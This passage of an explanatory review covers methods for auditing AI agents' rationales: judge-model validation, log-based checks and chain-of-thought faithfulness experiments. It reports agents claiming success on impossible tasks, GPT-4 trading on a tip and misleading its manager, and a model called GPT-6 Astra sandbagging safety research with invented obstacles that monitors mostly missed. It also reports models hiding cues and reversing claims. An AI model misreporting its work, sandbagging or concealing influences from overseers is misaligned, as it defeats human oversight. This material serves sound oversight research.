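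Showing the judges examples of the expert's assessments didn't reliably help. On sufficiency, kappa rose from −0.03 to 0.20 for Gemma 2 27B but fell from 0.40 to 0.30 for Llama. These are open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a stronger model wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because the wide intervals come mostly from the small sample. Halving their width would take about four times as many documents, or about 120 in total.

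### Testing the scorers with planted defects

Researchers can also damage a rationale on purpose and check whether its score falls. The amount of damage then serves as the standard, so experts don't have to grade every text. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, applied this to reasoning texts that five models wrote about 8,600 political claims. They randomly assigned each text a target of zero to six defects, drawn from 14 kinds. Some defects disrupted individual steps or the overall structure, and others added surface noise. A text with p defects had a target quality score of 1 − 0.1p.

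The researchers compared this target with several automatic scores using Somers' D. For two texts with different amounts of damage, D is the probability that a score ranks the less damaged text higher, minus the probability that it ranks that text lower. A perfect score has a D of 1 and a random one has a D of 0. If there are no ties, a D of 0.10 means the score puts 55% of pairs in the right order.

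| Method | Somers' D |
|---|---|
| ROSCOE, average of its component scores | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| ReCEval | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Judge model | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| MarODE, the researchers' own method | 0.24 to 0.29 |

ROSCOE and ReCEval are established sets of measures for step-by-step reasoning. According to Nandi and colleagues, ROSCOE had correlated perfectly on many datasets with the defects its own developers had planted, so the new kinds of damage made a large difference. Li and colleagues had already found ROSCOE noisy and sensitive to writing style, so they preferred judge models, but the judge model did even worse in this test.

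The test is harsh, however, because each text received only one level of damage, so the comparison was mostly between different texts. A poor text with no planted defects could deserve a lower score than a good text with one, and even an ideal scoring method would then fall short of 1. Comparing each text with a damaged copy of itself would be fairer. The target also treats all defects as equally serious, although breaking an argument matters more than adding noise. The researchers designed both the defects and MarODE, which may have given MarODE an advantage.

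A second test used human ratings instead of planted defects. Three experts rated 600 reasoning texts from four collections covering logic, science, mathematics and general knowledge. The judge model's D with their ratings was between 0.00 and 0.07, and MarODE's was between 0.17 and 0.34. The judge therefore did poorly even without planted defects. Even at its best, MarODE would put only about two in three pairs of texts in the same order as the experts.

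### Whether a judge's reasons drive its verdict

A judge model usually explains its scores, and its explanations raise the same question as an agent's. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant labels changed judges' verdicts and explanations. Let X be the texts under comparison, C a label attached to them, r the verdict and e the explanation. If the label has no influence, then

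P(r | X, C) = P(r | X),

and measurable properties of e, such as its wording, should also stay the same on average.

Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older method. In one test, they gave the judge the wrong labels, took its verdict, then revealed the correct labels and let it judge again. They tried three procedures:

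- **Direct:** the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Criteria:** the prompt also tells it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It can't change these notes later and must base its scores and verdict on them.

| Procedure | Ties when labels were hidden | Verdict changed when labels were corrected |
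|---|---|---|
| Direct | About 0% | 76–85% |
| Criteria | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 5–22% |

Listing criteria helped the judges recognise equal summaries but did little to stop them changing their verdicts when the labels changed. One reason may be that the prompts Tapwal and colleagues print for the first two procedures put the verdict field before the explanation, so the explanation probably comes too late to affect the verdict.

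The criteria prompt also made judges more vulnerable to padding. Adding redundant text to one summary raised the probability of a verdict in its favour by 0.09 to 0.14 with the criteria prompt, 0.04 to 0.11 with direct verdicts, and at most 0.02 with evidence first. A judge with this bias would favour an agent that writes long rationales, and could describe the padding as useful detail.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a great deal under different labels even when the verdict didn't, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those distances are hard to believe because, under their formula of (1 − cos θ)/2, the cosine similarity would be between −0.5 and −0.62, as if the explanations had nearly opposite meanings. In the padding test, the same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28, which is more plausible for two explanations of one verdict.

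The evidence-first results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the notes determine the verdict. A judge could favour one summary from the start and choose quotations to support it. Tapwal and colleagues accept this and describe resistance to irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. They give no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

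### Validating a judge model

A security team that wants a judge model to grade its agent's rationales should first have several analysts grade the same sample independently. Their agreement shows how well defined the task is. If the analysts reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them may be doing as well as another analyst would. If only one analyst grades the sample, the team can't tell a judge's error from a reasonable difference of opinion.

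The sample should include sound rationales and copies of them with planted defects, such as a missing fact, an invented one or a reason that contradicts the verdict. The team can then measure how many defects the judge catches and how often it objects to a sound rationale. The team should also hide the agent's name, since labels can sway a judge, and check whether padding a rationale raises its score. Li and colleagues recommend using several judge models and reporting each one's results. An average could hide a gap as large as the 22 points between the two judges in *The Patent Lottery*.

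These error rates also allow the team to correct the judge's totals. Let s be the share of defective rationales that the judge flags, f the share of sound ones it flags by mistake, and q the share it flags overall. The estimated share that is really defective is

d = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the judge catches 80% of defects, wrongly flags 10% of sound rationales, and flags 17% of the agent's rationales overall. Then d = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, so about 10% of the agent's rationales are defective. The correction works only if real defects are about as easy to spot as the planted ones. To check that, analysts have to read a sample of the agent's rationales, including some that the judge passed.

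## Comparing what agents say with records of what they did

Many rationales include statements about what the agent did, such as opening a record, running a test or receiving a certain value from a tool. An evaluator can check these statements directly against the execution log, which the agent doesn't write, without needing an expert or a judge model.

In the invented alert case, the remark about "suspicious mailbox activity" happens to be true, but the agent never opened the mailbox record. An analyst may skip the mailbox because the agent seems to have checked it. Another alert with the same title could be a false alarm, and the agent could not detect that without opening the record.

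The log shows what information the agent had when it made its decision. This rules out some explanations, but it isn't enough to determine why the agent escalated. For example, if the agent looked up the sign-ins only after escalating, they can't have been the reason.

A log can also be incomplete. An auditor can conclude that the agent never opened the mailbox only if the software records every way of opening it, including tool calls, commands and file access. Even when a log entry shows that a tool returned a value, that value may be wrong.

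### Reports that claim more than the run supports

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, study agents that fail at a task but report success. They call this "completion unfaithfulness" and define it with two yes-or-no judgements. Let x be the user's instruction, τ the recorded run and R the final report.

- φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise.
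- φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed it, and 0 otherwise.

A report is completion-unfaithful when φ_exec < φ_report, that is, when the run gets 0 and the report gets 1. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A report that admits failure is faithful, and so is one that gives an answer from a substitute source and discloses the substitution. The label can depend on small details, such as which number the agent gives when it has to count something in a file it can't open. An answer of −1 is faithful because it signals a problem, while 0 is unfaithful because it looks like a real count.

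By this definition, the alert agent's report is unfaithful if the triage procedure requires a mailbox check, because the remark implies that the agent did one. The report would be faithful if the agent had written, "The title mentions mailbox activity, which I have not checked."

To measure how often agents do this, Xu and colleagues gave them tasks they could not complete as asked. The file reader was broken, the file didn't contain the answer, or the agent could not download the document it needed. Because the researchers knew that φ_exec was 0, annotators only had to read the final report. One task was to download and summarise the proceedings of a physics meeting in 2033. The agent saved a file that contained only an error message, wrote a summary of the meeting's debates anyway, and reported that the analysis was complete.

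The table shows the share of these impossible tasks that ended in an unfaithful report, excluding runs whose output was too incomplete to judge.

| Instruction to the agent | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 57.9% | 80.9% |
| Neutral | 57.9% | 73.6% |
| Report what could not be verified | 37.7% | 33.1% |

The instruction to be open about limits helped a lot, but about a third of the reports were still unfaithful. The models were small open ones and every task was impossible, so the figures don't measure how often agents misreport ordinary work.

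Xu and colleagues then tested ways of detecting unfaithful reports on a mix of impossible and ordinary tasks. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfaithful run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one (0.5 is chance). Two judge models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, read either the final report alone or the report with the full log. Adding the log raised DeepSeek-V3.2's AUC from 0.76–0.79 to 0.81–0.84, depending on the agent. It barely helped GPT-4o-mini, whose AUC on Qwen3 8B's runs fell from 0.79 to 0.72. The researchers suspect that tool errors and abandoned drafts in the log distracted it.

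Their own detector, a simple classifier trained on the agent model's internal activity, reached 0.91 to 0.93. When it signalled a high risk, the software prompted the agent to check its evidence and correct its report. This reduced the average rate of unfaithful reports from 57% to 16% across the six combinations in the table.

Even this detector would raise many false alarms where misreporting is rare. For Qwen3 8B, about 78% of the detector's flags were correct in data where about 31% of runs were unfaithful. If only 5% of runs were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

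### Which parts of a record come from the agent

An auditor also needs to know who wrote each part of a record. Vispute and Kadam propose a format, the Agent Execution Record, that keeps the agent's explanations apart from independently captured actions. The agent fills in these fields:

- **Intent:** why it chose the step.
- **Observation:** what it concluded from the result.
- **Inference:** how that conclusion changes what it will do next.
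- **Plan:** the steps it intends to take and, if it revises them, the reason.
- **Verdict:** its conclusion, with a confidence score, the steps that support it and the alternatives it rejected.

The agent lists its tool calls too, but other software independently logs its requests to tool servers, commands and file changes, and the agent can't alter these logs. After the run, a script compares the two records and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score accounts for real calls missing from the agent's record, calls the agent made up and calls to a different tool from the one it named. The script also compares inputs. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when its call had specified Ashburn.

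None of this verifies the intent, observation or inference, and the paper lists four risks with these self-reported fields. The agent may give a coherent account that doesn't match how it decided. It may fill the fields with plausible but empty text. Different model families explain themselves in different styles, which makes them harder to compare. And prompting for reasons may produce more words without more insight.

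Vispute and Kadam reply that doctors' case notes and legal opinions are also self-reported, yet people use them for audits. They argue that researchers need structured records before they can study how faithful the reasons are. That is reasonable, but the proposal has no results yet. In the planned evaluation, experts would rate the stated intent of 50 steps. The captured calls would show, for example, whether an agent that said it would rule out a network fault had run the relevant check.

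The alert agent can get a perfect fidelity score even though its rationale contains an unsupported statement, because the score covers only actions. The agent never opened the mailbox, so its record matches the captured calls exactly as long as it doesn't list a call that opened it.

### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

To catch the mailbox remark, a reviewer has to start from the claim and look for whatever supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a system that organises the log for this purpose. It runs beside the agent and builds a graph in three layers:

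1. Trace records preserve what the software captured, such as messages, tool calls and outputs.
2. Evidence nodes group related records into a unit of work, such as a command with its output, or represent an object such as a file or plot.
3. Workflow nodes group those units into phases, such as inspecting data, checking a result or making a claim.

Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, a script "uses" a data file and "produces" a table, a test checks the script, and the table "supports" a claim in the final report. A reviewer can follow these links back from the claim and open the original records. In the alert case, no link should lead from the mailbox remark to a mailbox record.

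Kim and colleagues illustrate the system with two sessions. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality readings, and the graph linked the agent's account of the daily pattern to the tables and plot it was based on. The graph also included a failed first attempt and the repair that followed, though there was no sign of either in the finished report.

In the other session, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The agent checked how similar functions handle missing points in the network only after the first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The final message reported one passing test run, but tests can pass without covering everything the reader cares about. The graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

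Only the bottom layer is a direct record. A language model groups the records and selects which link to draw, so a "supports" link is that model's interpretation of the evidence. Kim and colleagues call the graph an audit aid for this reason and keep the original records visible. They don't measure how often the links are right, or whether the system would produce the same graph if run again.

### Writing the explanation from the log

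Another approach is to ignore the agent's rationale and have separate software explain the run. Vineis and colleagues first split the user's goal into requirements. At each step, they record three things about a requirement r:

- β(r) is 1 if the agent's next action treats r as settled.
- ε_int(r) is 1 if the agent's own text supports r.
- ε_ext(r) is 1 if something the environment returned, such as a tool output, supports r.

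These give eight combinations, each with a label. Suppose the requirement is to find out whether the mailbox has a new forwarding rule. Four of the labels would apply as follows:

| β | ε_int | ε_ext | Label | In the alert case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded | A tool returned the rule and the agent moved on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self grounded | The agent asserted the rule in a thought, but no tool returned it |
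| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | The agent acted as if it had checked, with no support in the log |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence | A tool returned the rule, but the agent treated the matter as open |

Vineis and colleagues count "self grounded" as a case where behaviour and evidence agree. A security team shouldn't count it as agreement, because an agent could then support a claim just by writing it down first.

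A language model proposes entries for a structured report and must point to the place in the log that supports each one. Ordinary code rejects pointers that are missing or of the wrong kind, then determines the labels. The model then writes a short explanation from the finished report, without seeing the raw log.

To test the structured reports, human annotators built reference versions for 32 runs in which agents answered questions with tools. The score is

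NFI = requirements represented correctly / requirements in the reference,

with both totals taken over all steps. Reports from the full procedure averaged 0.816. When the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled in the same form in one go, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero. The score is strict. Any error in a requirement's status or supporting evidence makes the whole entry wrong, so 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of the content was false. The annotators also used the researchers' own scheme, which may have suited the procedure designed around it.

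Human ratings of the final explanations show the same pattern. Evaluators accepted all 32 explanations from the full procedure as at least partly faithful to the log, but rejected 46% of those the model wrote directly from the log. A judge model's ratings were much more lenient. Of the 23 direct explanations that both assessed, the judge approved the overall quality of 83%, while people approved 22%.

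Even the better explanations describe an agent's behaviour rather than its causes. The claim that an agent treated a requirement as settled is an inference from its next action, and the framework can't explain anything the log doesn't record.

### Trading agents

Finance is a useful test of these methods because trading firms already keep detailed records, and outsiders such as brokers hold some of them. In their survey of trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from records alone.

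They use an invented purchase of Nvidia shares. On day 1, an agent receives a doctored headline about an upgrade and stores the belief that the outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. A loss on day 9 leads to a review. The record of the day 5 order would look like this:

| Field | Content | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | The headline, its feed and arrival time, and share prices | Internal record, checked externally |
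| Retrieved context | The stored belief and its link to the headline | Internal record |
| Model and configuration | The versions and settings in use | Internal record |
| Rationale and confidence | "Upgrade signals upside", 90% | The agent's account |
| Intent and authorisation | Buy 1,000 shares, within the limit, with the desk head's approval | Internal record |
| Fill | The broker bought 800 of the 1,000 shares | External record |
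| Replay | The same order in most reruns | Repeated test |

Ren and colleagues mark the rationale as the only field that relies on the agent's own account. The reviewer can find the fault without the rationale, because the original news source doesn't contain the headline and the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares while the agent's books show 3,000.

The rationale also fits the records, since a headline about an upgrade did arrive and the agent retrieved the belief based on it. The stated reason is therefore possible, but the records don't show that the agent would have held back without the headline. The agent also writes the stored belief, so it is an independent record only if the agent can't change it later. Ren and colleagues likewise class any record that an agent can rewrite as self-report.

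Existing studies rarely keep such complete records. Ren and colleagues' reconstruction test requires dated inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between order and intent, the model's configuration and any human intervention. The studies they reviewed recorded at most three of these five. They call their coding of the studies provisional, partly because they could read some only in summary.

They also cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, then a leading model, played a trader under pressure. After getting a tip based on inside information, GPT-4 acted on it more often than not, and it usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate almost to zero. The experiment is too old to indicate how often current models would do this, but it shows what an audit based on the agent's report would have missed. A manager who could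 see in a log that the tip arrived before the order would have grounds to question a report that left out the tip.

Statements that sound compliant are not much better as evidence. Ren and colleagues describe a later simulation in which the researchers recorded what agents said separately from the orders the agents attempted. Agents that cited the rules did not necessarily place orders that followed them.

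Rerunning a decision can also leave an auditor uncertain. In another study in the survey, leading models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. If a rerun produces a different order, the cause could be ordinary randomness, so the auditor needs several reruns and a record of the model's exact configuration.

How often agents mention a reason may not show how much they relied on it. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran agents based on 21 models for 50 trading days, using live data on American shares and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Another model labelled whether each day's reasoning mentioned the news, past prices or the agent's current holdings. Agents mentioned news most often in both markets, and Yu and colleagues conclude that they relied on it more heavily in the prediction markets than for shares.

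The labels show only that the agents mentioned news more. A log wouldn't show whether they relied on it more, because every agent received news, prices and holdings at each step. Yu and colleagues separately calculated what the agents would have earned if their decisions had taken effect days late. Returns fell by about 2% in the prediction markets, which suggests that the agents were responding to current information. But a delay makes all three kinds of information out of date together, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

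### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

A false reason for failing can be harder to catch than a false claim of success. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. If an agent does this and then reports that it couldn't finish, its explanation is false, but its report is still faithful by Xu and colleagues' definition because the report and the run both show that the task is incomplete.

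A log can show that some of the obstacles an agent reports were invented. If an agent says it dropped an approach because the tests failed, but the log shows that they passed, the excuse is false. But the log of one task can't show whether the agent would have kept going if the same work had served a different purpose.

OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when it framed the work as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well under both framings.

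The comparison showed that the amount of work Astra completed was associated with the work's stated purpose. Astra had not disclosed this. It would have been hard to notice by reading individual runs. Astra left about 84% of the items unfinished even under the capabilities framing, so another failure with a plausible excuse would not have stood out. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and broader testing had not pointed to it either. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI had found Astra less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

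The two percentages are averages, so we can't tell from them which failures were due to the framing. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

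## Experiments that change the case and watch the explanation

OpenAI detected GPT-6 Astra's underperformance by changing the stated purpose of a coding task while keeping the work the same. Researchers can test a rationale in a similar way by changing one factor in a case, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the rationale mentions that factor. The altered case is called a counterfactual.

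In the alert case, suppose the security team changes only the name of the foreign country. The new country is just as far away, so the journey is still impossible in forty minutes, but the agent now closes the alert instead of escalating it. Its original rationale cited the two sign-ins but didn't name the country, so an analyst reading it could not have known that the country's name decided the case.

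This is a completeness test that uses a list of causes. The agent gets full credit for the sign-ins on the list of five facts, but it loses credit on a list of causes for leaving out the country. The country could be a valid reason, since the team may have seen a series of attacks from there, but the rationale should have mentioned it.

Since a single changed verdict could be chance, the team should run both versions many times and calculate

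effect = P(escalate | original) − P(escalate | changed copy).

If the agent escalates the original in 18 of 20 runs and the changed copy in 6 of 20, the effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The team can test the agent's stated reasons in the same way. If moving the sign-ins from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m. reduces the count only from 18 to 17, the estimated effect of the hour is 0.05, which could easily be chance. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines "causal concept faithfulness" as the match between the effects of concepts and how often explanations mention them. This agent would do badly on that measure, because it cites the hour but not the country.

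A stated reason can be true even if removing the fact it cites has little effect. Suppose either the sign-ins or the second-factor reset would be enough to make the agent escalate. Removing only one would leave the verdict unchanged, so the team would have to remove both to see their effect.

The team also has to think of a factor, such as country, before it can test it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations. The search found some in simulated hiring. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 100 irrelevant factors would seem to matter by chance, so the search uses a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows.

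### Deleting the evidence

An older family of tests, like the two faithfulness measures in the study of legal predictions, deletes evidence instead of replacing it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such measures for rationales that consist of passages highlighted in the input. Let x be the input, r the highlighted passages, x∖r the input without them, and m(·)_j the probability the model gives to its original prediction j. Then

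comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

A high comprehensiveness score suggests the cited passages influenced the prediction. A low sufficiency score means the passages alone nearly preserve the model's confidence. Suppose the agent gives escalation a probability of 0.90 on the full record, 0.50 without the sign-ins and 0.75 with only the sign-ins. A rationale that cites the sign-ins then has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.15. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the cited passages.

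DeYoung and colleagues used these measures to compare ways of finding the words that mattered to a model. On film reviews, they tried attention weights, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word when it combines information from the text, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of the text. They averaged the scores over several amounts of deleted text.

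| Method | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random words | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had highlighted, but deleting the words LIME picked reduced the model's confidence more. The method that agreed better with people was therefore worse at finding the words that affected the model's confidence most.

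Deleting words can also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may lose confidence for that reason even if the missing words were unimportant. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested this with a detector for such unusual inputs. For an off-the-shelf model, the detector often flagged texts with erased or masked words, but not texts in which an editing model had replaced the words with natural alternatives. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on texts with missing words so that they are no longer unusual. But this changes the model, and a team that uses a commercial agent usually can't do it.

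In the alert case, a blank country field might look like tampering and give the agent a new reason to escalate. Using another country's name avoids this, but that name has its own associations, so the team should try several. If the rationales are free text, someone also has to decide which part of the record each reason refers to. "Suspicious mailbox activity" could refer to the alert's title or to the mailbox record, and deleting one may have a different effect from deleting the other.

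### Hints in exam questions

Most experiments on written reasoning add a factor to the case. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 put misleading cues into prompts, such as patterns in the position of the right answer. The cues changed models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the cues.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

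Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint and depended on it. It found that the text did both in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

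A second scoring method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three judge models, gave 82.6%. The two methods differed most on hints involving social pressure.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
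| The answer expected by the grading software | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows how much the scoring rule matters. Models nearly always used words such as "professor" after this hint, but Claude often judged that their reasoning didn't depend on the hint. The relative rankings also changed between the two methods, although Young writes that they were stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models with one method and first with the other.

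A model can change its answer between two runs even without a hint, and Young compared only one run with the hint to one run without it. Some of the cases counted as influenced may therefore not have been, so the 69.7% is a rough estimate of how often these models disclose an obvious hint.

By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to choose one option, so they may have had little reason to explain their choice in the answer. The gap still matters to a security analyst, who will often see only the final report.

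The older figures are also uncertain. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%, but used more explicit hints and a different judge. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a report on experiments run by an automated research system at Redwood Research, couldn't reproduce the 39% either. R1 seemed far more faithful when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result came close to Anthropic's when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts.

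That report covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. All 30 followed hints, although Anthropic had written that its newer models used them too rarely for the test to work. The models followed hints less often when the hint was wrong. They also disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The median gap was still 19 points after the report excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without help. If the same holds for alert triage, an agent may be least likely to mention the country when the other evidence also supports its verdict.

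The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. However, the judge had only summaries of their reasoning, so the models may have mentioned more of the hints in the full text.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

The hint results contributed to a wider argument that reasoning text doesn't explain a model's decisions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make models interpretable, and challenged that assumption. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that an explanation that leaves out the hint may just be incomplete. A model's internal computation involves many influences at once, so any short text about it has to leave some out.

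If the omission is only incompleteness, they argue, then sampling more explanations should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. They generated 128 responses per question and measured the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement among k responses:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the score for the small model Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 responses. The other two small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, more responses made little difference.

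This is weak support for the reply, because the score rises with k, the number of responses sampled, whenever some responses mention the hint. If 3 of 20 mention it, the score is 0.15 for one response and 0.60 for five, even though no explanation is more complete. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints count against this reading, but a hint that almost no response mentions would also produce flat results. An analyst also normally reads one rationale, not the best of 16.

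Their other main argument is stronger. They tested whether the hint's influence passes through the reasoning text even when the text doesn't mention it. To do this, they gave the model the question without the hint, together with reasoning it had written when the hint was present:

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In this formula, p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning written without the hint, and c_h is the reasoning written with it. For the professor hint, the effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Even reasoning that never mentioned the professor moved the model toward the professor's answer, so the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying one already chosen.

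But text can influence a decision without disclosing what shaped the text. The country's name might lead the triage agent to write at length about the danger of the sign-ins, and that passage might then lead it to escalate. The passage would be a real cause of the verdict, but the analyst wouldn't learn from it that the country's name had played a part. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint experiments usefully measure whether a model reports a known influence, but they object to calling every failure to do so unfaithful. The omission matters for an audit whether or not it is called unfaithful.

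Their judge model was also poor at recognising acknowledgements. Only 36% of those it identified were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other comparisons using only texts that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

Another reply, from a comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, is that a model can use an obvious hint without writing out any reasoning. If a harmful plan requires several steps of thought, the model may have to write them down. On this view, a model's failure to mention easy hints is weak evidence about whether people could catch such a plan by reading its reasoning.

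Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on 11 models. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag, while the complex one gave a rule that the model had to work out, such as a piece of arithmetic. They measured hidden use of the hint as

Δ = share of answers that follow the hint without acknowledging it − share that choose the same option with no hint.

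For simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, Δ fell close to zero for most models. The exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, although it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed them.

These results support reading the reasoning text to detect behaviour that requires some reasoning, but they don't fully establish why this helps. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it, or because writing out the calculation makes it less likely to use the answer. Models also often disclosed complex hints that they could have decoded without writing anything, so the need to write out the steps can't be the whole explanation. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this disclosure, and warn that different training could remove it.

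The country's name in the alert is like a simple hint, since the agent can react to it without calculating anything. Reasoning text is most likely to omit influences of this kind.

### When the cue comes from a tool

An exam question gives the model the hint in the prompt, whereas a triage agent usually finds facts in tool outputs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. Its cues revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, before the model advised on a question such as a vote on resettling refugees. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, and it was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

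They then took the answers that matched the preference and measured how often the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the same text came from a tool instead of the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. Asking them to name the sources of relevant information narrowed it for seven models, though sometimes by making them less open about the user's message.

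In the alert case, the country reaches the agent as a raw log entry from a tool, which combines the two conditions that reduced disclosure. The comparison is limited because a political preference is not evidence about an attack, and because the researchers wrote the tool call for the model instead of letting it choose one. Some of the answers counted as undisclosed influence may also have matched the preference by coincidence, since each issue had two sides and only 43% to 58% of the answers matched.

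Models can also change what a document says without disclosing the change. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, where "faithful" means true to the source, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what the model believed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave acceptable summaries of 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with, 32 percentage points lower than for those it agreed with. When GPT-4o reasoned before altering a claim, it most often discussed structure or style and didn't mention whether the claim was true. A triage agent that summarised log entries this way would give the analyst distorted evidence as well as an incomplete rationale.

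Zahraei et al. and Dhoot et al. both found that concealment increased during direct preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one version of Tulu 3, the share of summaries of safety-related documents that reversed a claim without disclosure rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. OLMo 3 followed hints less often after this stage, but when it did follow them, it concealed them more often. Training that makes an agent less easily misled may therefore also make its remaining errors harder to detect.

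### Reports that change when the task doesn't

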